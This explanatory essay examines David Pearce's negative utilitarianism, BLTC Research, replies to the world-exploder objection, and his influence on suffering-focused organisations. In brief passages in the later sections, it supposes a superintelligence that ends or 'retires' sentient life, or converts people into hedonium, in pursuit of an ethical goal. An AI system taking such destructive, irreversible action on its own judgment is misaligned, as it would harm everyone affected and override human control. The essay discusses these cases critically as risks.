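# David Pearce's negative utilitarianism and its influence on suffering-focused ethics

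## What does David Pearce believe about suffering, and what is BLTC Research?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who holds that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters in ethics, and that biotechnology should one day end it in every creature able to feel. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford on a scholarship but dropped out. Sosis (2023) introduces him as an independent philosopher in *What It's Like to be a Philosopher*. He set out his programme in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto he self-published online. In 1998, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes the use of technology to extend human capacities. Much of what Pearce has written since appears on websites he runs under the name BLTC Research.

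Pearce's moral theory is a form of negative utilitarianism (NU), the view that we should minimise total suffering. The theory is bleak and has few adherents, but it underlies his writing, which is mostly about bliss.

### BLTC Research

BLTC Research's *Mission Statement* gives its founding year as 1995 and its purpose as "paradise-engineering", which means redesigning the biology of feeling. It also expresses the hope that this will become an academic discipline and an applied science. The group's initials began as a joke and stood for Better Living Through Chemistry, after an old motto of the chemical company DuPont. The group later dropped the expansion because, according to its *Paradise-Engineering FAQ*, the slogan understated the moral urgency of the project.

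BLTC Research's only tenet is that biotechnology should abolish suffering throughout the living world. Despite its name, its mission statement and FAQ list no laboratory, staff or experiments, though the FAQ mentions a scattered network of sympathisers. The mission statement gives a street address in Brighton and an e-mail address for "dave". The organization has no formal membership and does not ask the public for money, though it invites billionaires to write in confidence. It advises supporters who ask what they can do to put up a web page.

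In practice, BLTC Research is Pearce's one-man publishing imprint. According to his index page for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, it had 167 websites in 2026, including HedWeb, which hosts the manifesto, and a general reference site on utilitarianism. Its book catalogue lists 2,001 old, new and forthcoming titles, although Pearce summed up his output for 2024 as one book and 2,001 covers.

### Replacing pain

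BLTC's single tenet is that biotechnology should be used to end involuntary suffering in all sentient life, which Pearce calls the abolitionist project. He expects better mood drugs to contribute early, because he thinks routine gene therapy to lift adults' mood is decades away at best. He also expects parents to choose their children's genes. Since few will pick a disposition to depression or anxiety, the average mood of the species should rise without anyone having to adopt a moral theory. He expects meat grown from cells to become cheaper than meat from factory farms. For wild animals, he proposes contraception and gene drives, which are engineered stretches of DNA that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half. Gene drives can therefore spread a trait through a wild population even when the trait lowers fitness.

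In 1995 Pearce guessed that the last unpleasant experience on Earth would be that of some obscure sea creature a few centuries later. William Joy (2025) asked him in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* whether he still thought so, and Pearce said yes. He had not foreseen gene drives, which he said might end suffering in other animals before humans, but he saw slaughterhouses still spreading and no global consent to rewriting nature. On HedWeb (2026), he wondered whether artificial intelligence could cut the time to decades, but doubted that politics would allow it.

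Pain is useful because it warns people of harm, making them pull their hands out of fires, for example. Pearce argues that a drop in pleasure could also serve as a warning, because a signal depends on the difference between two states, and both can be pleasant. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he schematically puts today's range of feeling at −10 to +10 and imagines descendants whose range runs from +70 to +100. Someone living at +95 who touched a hot stove might drop to +72. The drop would warn them but leave them far above hedonic zero, the point that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Pearce calls such a system gradients of bliss and compares it to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

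Pearce therefore does not want everyone to be uniformly ecstatic, because a mind could not learn anything from a mood that never varied. He would also use prosthetic sensors, which would feel nothing, to take over some of pain's functions.

The argument shows that a warning need not hurt, but there is only indirect evidence that a painless warning would be urgent enough. Pearce points to "hyperthymic" people, who are born with an unusually high default mood, and above all to Jo Cameron, whose mutations leave her almost without pain or anxiety. Her case suggests that someone with a very cheerful baseline can live an ordinary adult life. But Cameron lacks most of the pain signal, and no gentler signal has replaced it. Pearce wants researchers to study such people for pitfalls before anyone copies their genes.

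### Four views and three worlds

Someone can support all this without being a negative utilitarian. The theories conflict only when reducing suffering also requires reducing happiness.

*Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2022) describes classical utilitarianism, which Vinding used to hold, as the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. Strict negative utilitarianism (NU) gives happiness no weight of its own. On the standard account in the EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism*, an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. Lexical NU also puts suffering first but uses happiness to break ties, much as the second letters of two words determine their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. A lexical threshold view gives this absolute priority only to the worst suffering, and allows enough happiness to outweigh anything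 milder.

Suppose we can measure suffering and happiness in three worlds. World A contains 10 units of suffering and 1,000 of happiness. World B contains 9 units of suffering and no happiness, and world C contains 9 units of suffering and 500 of happiness.

| View | What decides | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Happiness minus suffering | A (990), C (491), B (−9) |
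| Strict NU | Suffering alone | B and C tie, then A |
| Lexical NU | Suffering, then happiness if suffering is equal | C, B, A |
| Lexical threshold view, all suffering mild | Happiness minus suffering | A, C, B |
| Lexical threshold view, only A has suffering past the threshold | The suffering past the threshold | C, B, A |

The last two rows depend on how severe the suffering is, which the totals don't show. If A's ten units are headaches and dull afternoons, none of them crosses the threshold, so in the simplest version of the view ordinary subtraction applies and A ranks first again. If one of the ten is a bout of torture, and B and C contain nothing comparable, A ranks last however much happiness it contains.

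A weaker position gives suffering extra weight by multiplying each unit of it by *w*. A's lead over C is then 500 − *w*, and its lead over B is 1,000 − *w*. With a weight of 10, the ranking is still the classical one. Above 500, C overtakes A, and above 1,000, B does too, which produces the lexical order. *Why Not To Be Negative*, a critique from the classical side, emphasizes this convergence, arguing that a classical utilitarian who sets the value of pleasure low enough will agree with the negative utilitarian on every practical matter. The weighted and lexical views still differ in principle, because adding enough happiness to A would return it to first place under any finite weight, but no amount would do so under lexical NU.

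### From strict to lexical

Pearce first set out his position in section 2.7 of the manifesto, "Why Be Negative?", which is part of a chapter he tells readers they can safely skip. The chapter, titled *Why?* on HedWeb, dates from 1995; only the replies to objections in chapter four are newer. In it, Pearce describes an ethic that gives moral value only to actions that reduce suffering. On this view, pleasure has no inherent moral value, and ethically it would not have mattered if nothing had ever existed. This is strict negative utilitarianism, which ranks B and C equally. Pearce immediately adds that it is only one denomination of a "broad church", and that ordinary utilitarians also have reason to support his programme because they will count the future bliss as good in itself.

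Pearce also argues in the chapter that suffering is objectively bad. He compares value with the colour red as we experience it. Redness exists only in minds, but minds are part of the physical world, so a person who reports seeing red can be reporting a fact. Likewise, he thinks the badness of agony is built into how it feels. In 2025 he extended the argument to other creatures, reasoning that science gives him no reason to think he is special, so if suffering is bad for him, it is bad for anyone. The analogy does not establish that suffering has priority over happiness. Pearce says in the same chapter that joy feels valuable by its nature, and a classical utilitarian could make the same argument for pleasure.

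The priority rests instead on compassion at the extremes, and on a remark that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some could justify Auschwitz. This remark has misled people about Pearce's position. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a much-cited 2013 essay, Toby Ord quoted a version of it and cautiously took Pearce for a threshold theorist. The inference is natural, since someone can believe that no happiness could justify Auschwitz without believing the same of a headache. But in section 2.7 Pearce denies that any pleasure has moral value, which rules out the threshold reading. As an argument for negative utilitarianism of any kind, the remark is weak. *Why Not To Be Negative* replies that the happiness required may be possible even if we can't imagine it.

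In the May 2025 interview, he told Joy that he is a "lexical" negative utilitarian, another new label, and that he had learned this only from Wikipedia. By his definition, happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, so C now beats B. Two sentences later he returned to the strict view, saying that all that ethically matters is minimising, preventing and finally abolishing experience below hedonic zero. His label has changed more than his views. He still calls himself hardcore, and he would still refuse a joyful city that depended on one child's torment, the bargain in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas".

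Pearce was less sure that pain is also in fact stronger than pleasure. He shares the intuition that the worst agony is more intense than the best pleasure, but noted that starving rats which refuse to cross an electrified grid for food will cross it to stimulate their brains' reward system.

### Does negative utilitarianism want bliss?

Pearce also told Joy that NU, properly understood, favours "outrageously wonderful" paradise-engineering. A negative utilitarian wants to eliminate boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life is not better than it is, and a merely adequate future would leave some of that regret.

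Two populations could both be free of boredom, disappointment and wistfulness, with one living in superhuman joy and the other in mild contentment because its designers removed only the capacity for boredom. The argument gives no reason to prefer the first, because it relies entirely on the badness of discontent, which neither population feels. It also gives no reason to prefer either population to an uninhabited planet, where there is no discontent either. *Why do you reject negative utilitarianism* accurately states the general position that people who hold the strict view value good experiences as a means of reducing suffering.

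Ord gives a sharper case, in which a flawless utopia is about to lose almost all its joy and sink to a life of muzak and potatoes, with no suffering before or after. A strict negative utilitarian is indifferent to the loss, but a lexical one would save the utopia, without appealing to boredom, because happiness breaks the tie when suffering is equal. If Pearce means the label he took from Wikipedia, he already has a reason to want bliss, though it is fragile, because a single extra twinge of suffering on the blissful side would reverse the verdict.

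A better instrumental argument can be drawn from Pearce's numbers. People whose feelings range from +70 to +100 could lose much of their happiness without suffering, whereas one bad mutation could make someone at +1 miserable. Bliss would then be a safety margin, but this argument still treats happiness as a means and justifies only as much of it as safety requires. Pearce seems to have seen this in 2005, when he wrote that negative utilitarianism does not call for endless amplification of the brain's reward circuitry and that most negative utilitarians would find such talk frivolous. He counted this as an advantage, since negative utilitarians could one day complete their task, while classical utilitarians would always have more happiness to create.

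### The pinprick

Those remarks come from *The Pinprick Argument*, a short BLTC Research essay signed "DP". In it, Pearce takes up what he considers a more serious challenge to NU than the objection that it would require destroying the world. The challenge is whether it would be better for life never to have arisen in a universe where the only unpleasant experience, ever, is one pinprick.

Strict and lexical negative utilitarianism both imply that a lifeless universe is better than one whose only suffering is a pinprick, since it contains less suffering. The usual reply is that a pinprick is pain without suffering, different in kind from bone cancer or bereavement, and so does not count. Pearce finds this ad hoc. Someone has to say where pain becomes suffering and who sets the limit, and the fate of a world then depends on a more or less conventional point on a continuous scale.

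Ord makes the same objection to threshold views as a proof. He orders intensities of suffering from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each step is only finitely worse than the one below, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, because a finite chain of finite ratios is finite. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick. If happiness can also grow step by step without limit, some larger amount outweighs agony, which threshold theorists deny. To keep the threshold, they must accept that some step in the series is more than finitely worse than the one below.

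The jump may be less arbitrary than Pearce makes it sound. One version sets the threshold at the point where the sufferer, at that moment, would no longer agree to go on in return for any future good, which at least settles who decides. Socrethics, a website on ethics, lists a threshold among several possible responses to the pinprick argument. On this view, happiness can compensate a person for their own suffering, but only while that suffering is tolerable.

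Pearce considers two other responses. The first is to object that talk of pinpricks trivialises the real world's horrors. He agrees that it does, but says this doesn't defend the theory's coherence. The second is to accept the conclusion, and he gives two arguments for doing so. He argues that natural selection shaped our moral intuitions to spread genes, so their strength is no more evidence that they are right than the strength of our intuitions about physics is. He also argues that nearly everyone who judges that no suffering could justify ending the world has felt a pinprick but not the worst suffering. Many people who have felt the worst suffering disagree, he says, citing about 800,000 suicides a year.

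The second consideration is stronger, but it supports a threshold theory rather than strict NU. People driven to suicide are evidence that some suffering is unbearable, as threshold theorists believe, but not that a pinprick outweighs a universe of joy. The first consideration can also be used against NU, because evolution produced the compassion from which Pearce says NU springs. He can reply that we feel the badness of agony directly and do not need intuition to detect it, but the felt badness of a pinprick is tiny. Pearce does not claim to have solved the problem. He concedes that almost everybody would think accepting the conclusion refutes strict NU, and that giving up the world over a pinprick risks making the theory look unserious.

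Pearce tries to show that classical utilitarianism faces the same problem. In his example, a godlike classical utilitarian adds up all the pleasures and pains in a world and finds them exactly equal. One more pinprick of pain would bring the total below zero, so it seems that this being, too, would have to end the world because of a pinprick.

The parallel is real but weaker than it looks. In the balanced world, the classical utilitarian was already indifferent between continuing and stopping, so any trifle could settle the choice. The negative utilitarian lets the pinprick outweigh unlimited joy in a world with nothing else wrong with it. A closer match is "Torture for Micro Pleasures", a case in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, where the classical sum allows minuscule pleasures, spread over enough people, to outweigh one person's century of torture. Both theories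 let trifles override something enormous, which is joy for the negative utilitarian and suffering for the classical utilitarian.

### The label

Pearce told Joy that he is always torn about discussing negative utilitarianism, because it distracts from the abolitionist project and may harm it. When negative utilitarianism comes up, the conversation turns to whether its adherents want to blow up the planet. People can support the project from many starting points. For example, no scripture forbids editing one's genes, Isaiah foretold a world without predators, and the World Health Organization already defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

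He had reached this view by 2005, when perhaps a few hundred people, or at most a few thousand, accepted the label "negative utilitarian". In the BLTC Research essay he concluded that preaching the ethic under that label was probably not the best way to promote it. He recommended campaigning openly for well-being alongside everyone else who dislikes needless suffering. By 2026 he was giving the same advice on HedWeb, on the grounds that naive suffering-focused ethics is depressing and loses most of its audience, and that competition for attention is fierce. Talk of bliss also reassures people who worry about human extinction that he has in mind "paradise - rather than oblivion".

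Pearce has not concealed any of this, since the theory has been on his websites for three decades. He is also right that the project does not depend on it. A fourth world, D, with no suffering and 1,000 units of happiness, would beat A, B and C on every view in the table, so a classical utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian could work towards it together. They would disagree about an empty world, with no suffering and no happiness. The classical utilitarian ranks it far below D, the lexical negative utilitarian ranks it below D only because happiness breaks the tie, and the strict negative utilitarian ranks the two equally.

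## If only suffering matters, why does Pearce oppose destroying the world?

The actual world contains torture, bereavement and animals being eaten alive, so strict and lexical negative utilitarianism (NU) both rank it below an empty world. It seems to follow that someone able to end all sentient life painlessly would have a duty to do so. This is the world-exploder objection, the best-known reason for rejecting the theory.

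### Smart's objection to Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the demand for the greatest happiness with a more modest demand for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". As Ord points out, Popper meant this as one of three practical principles for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. R. N. Smart treated the principle about suffering as a complete theory of right and wrong. In a two-page note in the journal *Mind* in 1958, he named the theory "negative utilitarianism" and argued against it.

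Suppose our only duty is to minimise suffering, and a ruler can end the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die, and so will their descendants. Ending the human race would prevent all that suffering and cause none, so the ruler must do it. Smart found this conclusion monstrous and rejected the theory that led to it. In *The Pinprick Argument*, a 2005 essay for BLTC Research, Pearce calls Smart's note the classic rebuttal and complains that it "baldly" alleges wickedness and absurdity. But the argument is hard to fault. The ruler's power is stipulated and nobody doubts that people will go on suffering, so the theory is the only premise left to reject.

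Knutsson (2019) traces the argument back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own view. Hedenius held that no goods can counterbalance certain sufferings, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. That is close to a lexical threshold view, and because some people do suffer that badly, it also implies that an empty world would be better. The argument has less force against views that merely give suffering extra weight. On such a view, a world with 10 units of suffering and 1,000 of happiness is still better than an empty one, as long as each unit of suffering counts for less than 100 units of happiness.

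In 2013, Ord restated the argument without assuming that the ending would be painless. He argued that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even violently, because the suffering this caused would be small compared with the suffering in everyday life.

### Distress and futility

Pearce conceded in 2005 that a negative utilitarian would have to accept the destruction if it could be painless. He denied that it could be, because planning or even contemplating it would cause distress. He thus rejects Smart's stipulation that the destruction is painless, but doesn't answer Smart's argument. His reply also fails against Ord's version, since the distress would be brief and Pearce believes that the suffering still to come is immense.

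Pearce gave a fuller version of this argument in 2021 as a guest on the discussion site The Philosophy Forum. He said that negative utilitarians want to abolish even disappointment. A policy that makes someone sad about losing a glorious future is therefore, other things being equal, not a negative utilitarian policy. But other things are not equal if the alternative is several more centuries of slaughterhouses and predation.

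His argument from futility is stronger. In 2005 he wrote that negative utilitarians will never persuade most people to end the world. He argued that if a policy is certain to fail and promoting it adds to suffering, negative utilitarians have a duty to argue against it. He also expected humans to settle the solar system soon, which would make extinction even less likely. That hasn't happened two decades later, but his point about persuasion doesn't depend on it.

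He called this approach indirect negative utilitarianism. It pursues the theory's aim through rules and goals that other people share, because pursuing it openly would fail or make things worse. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, the record of his forum answers, he admitted that it "is really just strict negative utilitarianism". A strict negative utilitarian who thinks carefully about consequences should already behave this way.

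Suppose future suffering will total 1,000 units if nothing changes, and a campaign for better biotechnology has a 10% chance of cutting the total to 300.

| Course of action | Expected suffering |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 |
| Campaign for biotechnology | 930 |
| Futile advocacy of destruction, which adds 5 units of distress | 1,005 |
| Certain and painless ending | 0 |

Pearce is right that futile advocacy is worse than doing nothing. It could also harm the campaign by leading the public to associate biotechnology with world-destruction. If that cut the campaign's chance of success from 10% to 5%, expected suffering would rise from 930 to 965. That increase of 35 is seven times the distress the advocacy causes directly.

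But the last row of the table is still zero. The campaign has lower expected suffering only because Pearce assumes the chance of ending the world is negligible. In this example, advocating destruction would have lower expected suffering if its chance of success were above 7.5%, and Smart's ruler is certain to succeed. Pearce has explained why a negative utilitarian in our position should not try to destroy the world, but not why it would be wrong for someone who could.

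### Refusing to have children

Humanity could also end without anyone being killed, if everyone stopped having children. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and Pearce partly agrees. On the forum he called himself a "soft" antinatalist. He thinks it is indefensible to bring pain-ridden life into the world without its consent, and he would not have children himself. But he doesn't campaign for others to abstain, and he rejects "hard" antinatalism, which offers childlessness as the solution to suffering.

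His objection is based on natural selection. If genes partly explain why some people are more inclined than others to remain childless, those people will leave fewer descendants, and each generation will contain a larger share of people who want children. Pearce made an early version of the argument in 2005, when he predicted that evolution would also weed out most advocates of negative utilitarianism. In 2021 he called the argument fatal to hard antinatalism, and he has repeated it since, including in 2026. An evolutionary psychologist made the same argument in a comment on a post by the antinatalist writers Häyry and Sukenick, but added that it holds only if the traits are heritable and antinatalists actually have fewer children.

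Even when both conditions hold, a belief can outlast the people who hold it. Celibate monastic orders have survived for centuries by recruiting other people's children. Antinatalists have a harder task because they would have to convince everyone. A small group that refused could repopulate the planet. Selection makes such groups more likely, but the need for unanimity would be a serious problem even without it.

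Pearce's own project faces the same difficulty. He told Joy in 2025 that unless all prospective parents edit their children's genes, the old genomes will persist and spread. His answer is that selection would favour the abolitionist project because parents ordinarily want happy children. That gives him an advantage over Benatar, but it wouldn't end all suffering, because some parents will refuse to edit their children's genes.

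### Wild animals and other worlds

Pearce's positive case for preserving civilisation is that only humans or their successors are technically capable of ending the cruelty in the rest of nature. He put this most directly in an undated remark, where he called it naive to suppose that a negative utilitarian would welcome human extinction. He added that only humans or their successors could take responsibility for our whole Hubble volume, roughly the observable universe.

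The reasoning is clearest in BLTC Research's *Quantum Ethics?*, which Pearce wrote in 2008 and last updated in 2015. A species needs language and tools to develop science, and it needs science to rewrite its own genes and redesign an ecosystem, which no reptile could do. If an asteroid had not killed the dinosaurs, he suggests, animals on Earth would presumably have gone on eating one another indefinitely. He is less ambitious about distance here than in the undated remark. He writes that rescue missions to other inhabited planets are feasible in theory within our galaxy, and perhaps within the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, but that the accelerating expansion of the universe rules out going much farther.

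On the forum in 2021, Pearce called it a tragedy that no such mission had ever reached Earth, where it could have prevented 540 million years of suffering. By 2025 he had concluded that biological humans would almost certainly never make the journey, and that the task would fall to artificial intelligence. According to HedWeb, he leans towards "Rare Earthism", the view that life hardly ever arises, but in a talk on these missions in London on 31 May he explored what would follow if that view was wrong.

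The argument about wild animals is a good reply to anyone who wants only humans to disappear, since the animals would be left to suffer with no prospect of help. If an objector instead imagines the end of all sentient life on Earth, the only relevant reply is that there may be suffering on other planets.

That possibility could be enough to justify survival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that worlds within reach contain 100,000 units of suffering, and a 20% chance that a surviving civilisation would end that suffering if it existed. Survival then prevents an expected 1,000 units, which is more than the 930 expected on Earth with the campaign, so a negative utilitarian should refuse even a certain and painless ending. This is Pearce's only reply that can succeed without changing Smart's stipulations about the ruler's power.

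It is also very sensitive to guesses. A spacefaring civilisation might create suffering as well as relieve it, and a 1% chance that it would create another 100,000 units cancels the benefit. Teo Ajantaival, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, stresses that nobody knows how common life is in the reachable universe, or whether a civilisation from Earth would use its resources in ways that cause more suffering than another civilisation would. He thinks this weakens the case for seeking an empty world. It also weakens the case for rescue missions, which would have nobody to rescue if life is as rare as Pearce suspects.

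### The sanctity of life and the OFF switch

Pearce wants negative utilitarians to restrain themselves, but he also wants rules that would stop anyone from acting on the world-exploder's reasoning. He calls this position "High-Tech Jainism", after the Indian religion whose followers try not to harm any living being, and set it out in The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014). In a piece for Metanaissance, he explained that he uses the name partly to counter the accusation that he wants to exterminate predators. He wants to change them genetically so that they no longer kill, and he thinks respect for the sanctity of life requires this.

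In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, a talk at the Sentient Futures Summit, Pearce (2026) proposed writing the sanctity of all sentient life into law and into the software of advanced artificial intelligence. He also proposed fixing suffering genetically, which he thinks would turn everyone into "an ardent life lover" and leave nobody with a motive for destruction.

On the forum, Pearce called the sanctity of life a fiction, but said he supports it in law because not doing so would probably have worse consequences. This position is indirect negative utilitarianism, and it is consistent. A person can think that a promise has no value in itself and still want courts to enforce promises. But someone who adopts a rule for its consequences will keep it only as long as they expect those consequences to be good. Putting the rule in a machine's code would help because the machine could not then recalculate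 the consequences and drop it.

Discussing how people misunderstand him in *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* (Sosis and Pearce 2022), Pearce said he would "fancifully" press an OFF button to end the horrors of Darwinian life, his term for life shaped by natural selection. He added that his advocacy of genetic reform should make clear that he is not plotting Armageddon. He also said that his old collaborator Nick Bostrom is appalled by this side of his ethics. Bostrom thinks life is fundamentally good and helped found the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

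In the May 2025 interview with Joy, Pearce said that non-existence would have been better than Darwinian life, but that "the world has no OFF switch" and we must act accordingly. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks artificial intelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, which Pearce said would align elegantly with traditional negative utilitarianism. "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong," he said, predicting hundreds of years of misery. He doubts that digital computers can have minds, and therefore that they can match every human ability. Later that year, however, he said that reading Yudkowsky's book might change his estimate.

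Pearce's opposition to destruction can still be sincere, because wishing that something had happened is different from thinking one should bring it about, and his theory gives him reasons for both attitudes. But his opposition depends heavily on there being no switch, and a superintelligence might have one. In the 2026 talk he listed an abolitionist superintelligence, meaning one built to end suffering, as a potential existential risk. On one slide he asked whether pain-ridden life should be reprogrammed or retired, followed by "What's the difference?" For a strict negative utilitarian, the two have equal value if they end suffering equally quickly and completely, but retirement might be quicker.

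### Would a classical utilitarian do any better?

Pearce responds that classical utilitarianism is also dangerous. For a classical utilitarian, people are an inefficient way of producing happiness. A superintelligence with classical utilitarian goals might therefore convert all the matter it could reach, including everyone's bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Pearce calls this material "utilitronium" or "hedonium", and the process a shockwave. He told Joy that NU would not require a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation in this way, which makes it less of an existential risk than classical utilitarianism. The 2026 talk listed the classical version as a danger too.

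The charge against classical utilitarianism is fair, but earlier in the interview Pearce had accepted the label "lexical" for his own view. If his project succeeded and everyone lived in bliss without suffering, a superintelligence could painlessly replace them with utilitronium that feels even more pleasure. Since neither outcome contains suffering, lexical NU implies that the happier one is better and that the replacement should go ahead. Only strict NU avoids this conclusion, because on that view it makes no difference whether the blissful civilisation survives. Two outcomes may never tie on suffering in today's world, but Pearce's project aims to create the conditions for such a tie.

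Knutsson makes the general argument without relying on futuristic scenarios. He compares Smart's objection, which he calls "the elimination argument", with an argument from replacement. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone if the killer could replace them with beings whose lives contained a greater surplus of happiness over suffering. In a world with no suffering and 1,000 units of happiness, if someone could painlessly kill the inhabitants and replace them with others who enjoyed 1,001 units, traditional utilitarianism would require it. Knutsson concludes that the elimination argument is no reason to reject NU in favour of traditional utilitarianism, since the replacement argument against the latter is at least as strong.

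One contributor to *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, an online discussion of the case, says that utilitarians would inevitably accept the replacement, and questions whether intuitions about particular cases are a good test of a moral theory. A negative utilitarian can say the same about Smart's ruler, and a utilitarian who dismisses intuitions about replacement cannot rely on them to object to the ruler.

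Both cases involve killing everyone, but replacement leaves a happy world behind and elimination leaves nothing. Someone who mainly objects to the killing should find them about equally bad. Someone who shares Ord's belief that happiness has positive value has a further objection to elimination, which Knutsson's comparison doesn't remove. People who think there are limits on what anyone may do to others, whatever the consequences, can reject both theories. Knutsson's argument works against the utilitarians who have most often used the world-exploder objection, but it gives everyone else no reason to accept NU.

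### Cooperation and autonomy

Other defenders have tried to make the theory less threatening to people who don't share it. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, which the NU Study Group published in 2015, says that trying to destroy the world would work against the goal of reducing expected suffering, and appeals to cooperation. Nearly everyone else wants humanity to survive, so a small group that worked against survival would make enemies of them and give them good reason to keep it away from power. If the group respects their wishes instead, it can ask for something in return. Ajantaival adds that people with many different values already want to prevent the worst outcomes, so there is plenty to agree on.

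This is a better practical argument than Pearce's appeal to distress, because cooperation would be worthwhile even if there were a slight chance of ending the world. But it works only while negative utilitarians need other people's goodwill, so it doesn't apply to Smart's ruler, who doesn't need it.

The philosopher Matti Häyry accepts that the objection defeats NU in its usual form, so he changes the theory. In his version, the aim is to reduce the frustration of people's needs, which include keeping control of their own lives as well as not suffering. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory requires a fuller ethical analysis before a decision, not just a comparison of totals. The ruler could no longer kill unwilling people just because doing so would reduce total frustration. Pearce cannot adopt this solution without giving up the claim that only suffering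 ultimately matters, because a person whom the ruler kills painlessly loses all control over their life but does not suffer.

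## Whom did Pearce influence, and how strong is the evidence?

Several people who read Pearce went on to write about suffering or to found organisations that try to prevent it. The best evidence of his influence is their own testimony, because they know better than anyone what changed their minds. Practical help is also good evidence, since it leaves dated records, although people can accept help without changing their beliefs. A seat on an advisory board shows that people knew and approved of each other, but sometimes little more. Similarity of ideas is the weakest evidence, because Pearce's readers could have found much the same ideas elsewhere.

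| Person or organisation | Testimony about Pearce | Help or endorsement from Pearce | Advisory role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Tomasik | Yes | A domain name and years of help with a website | Not applicable |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Only Tomasik's | None known | Yes, now ended |
| Magnus Vinding | Yes | Endorsed Vinding's book | Not applicable |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | Only Vinding's and Tomasik's | Endorsed both founders' books | None known |
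| Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering | None known | Recommends it to supporters | Yes, possibly out of date |

### Brian Tomasik

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist known for his work on wild-animal suffering. He began writing philosophy regularly in 2003, for weekly essays in his high-school English class, and in 2005 he began sending friends a collection of his journal entries. Tomasik writes in *History of This Website* that he was at that time "a very ordinary utilitarian" along the lines of the philosopher Peter Singer, and that he thought it morally important to create new happiness.

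In June 2006, aged 19, he read *The Hedonistic Imperative* and wrote to Pearce with questions. Pearce replied that his first thought had been "how can I encourage you to get a website?" and soon reserved a domain name for him. The public register of domain names, as cited in Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, supports this account with a registration date of 12 June 2006.

Tomasik's views changed during the same year. He thought about how awful suffering was, and Pearce's writing about it resonated with him. He also met another friend, who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. Ten years later, in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Tomasik (2016) called Pearce's book "one of the key factors" that led him to treat suffering as the most important altruistic priority. The essay argues against working on Pearce's biotechnological programme,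 so exaggerating the book's importance would not have helped his case. But he was writing about a friend, and he had last read the book in 2006.

The other friend may have influenced the eventual form of Tomasik's view more than Pearce did. Tomasik holds a lexical threshold view, with the threshold at the point where the sufferer would no longer consent to go on. This is much closer to the friend's position than to Pearce's strict negative utilitarianism. Tomasik also rejects Pearce's belief that suffering is objectively bad. He seems to have taken the emphasis on suffering from Pearce but left out much of the surrounding philosophy.

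Pearce and the programmer James Evans helped with Tomasik's website from 2006 until Tomasik moved it to a new address in 2014. Tomasik might have put his essays online without Pearce, since he had been circulating them for a year before he wrote to him, but he started learning HTML only after their exchange.

The site, which Tomasik renamed "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008, now holds more than 100 pieces. It had only about 145 unique page views a day in 2013, but some of the essays reached a wider audience. In 2006 Tomasik argued that activists should consider making lots of money. Effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, later took up that idea as "earning to give". His 2009 essay on wild-animal suffering appeared in an academic journal in 2015. Singer, whose utilitarianism was Tomasik's starting point, said in 2023 that work by Tomasik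 and two other writers had influenced his decision to discuss wild animals in *Animal Liberation Now*. He had previously thought the subject too speculative.

Pearce helped other utilitarians in the same way. One website that opened in 1999 included thanks to him for technical, financial and moral support. In a post on a utilitarian forum, Stafforini (2013) credited Tomasik's persistence and Pearce's generosity with bringing back a site about utilitarian philosophers.

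### The Foundational Research Institute

On 11 July 2013, Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would research future suffering. The Foundational Research Institute began that month, and Tomasik left his job at Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. The institute had no expenses in its first year because volunteers did all the work, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It later became known for its work on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

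The case for Pearce's influence on the founding depends on Tomasik. Jonas Vollmer and Lucius Caviola also co-founded the organisation, but their biographies on its website cover their careers and don't mention what drew them to the subject.

The institute also argued for its ethical position in ways that didn't require people to accept Pearce's theory. In *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, Gloor (2016) presented suffering-focused ethics as a family of views and gave four separate intuitions in its favour. Most of these views, unlike Pearce's, allow that other things matter besides reducing suffering.

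The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020, after moving to London. The center explained that the old name seemed confusing and grandiose for a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The staff decided to mention their concern with suffering in the tagline and mission statement instead of the name, because they had found that academics tended to associate the word "suffering" with direct charity or activism on near-term causes.

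Pearce had given similar advice in 2005, when he recommended promoting well-being without the label "negative utilitarian". Three years later, Tomasik took the word "utilitarianism" out of his site's title. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because people with an unpopular message can easily reach the same conclusion about presentation for different reasons. Tomasik was following a recommendation from a friend he doesn't name, and he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism. The Center was responding to feedback and its own experience with academics.

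The Center on Long-Term Risk listed Pearce as one of twelve unpaid advisors on an older team page, from 2023 or soon after. It described all twelve as reviewing and contributing to its research and activities, so the page gives little idea of what Pearce himself did.

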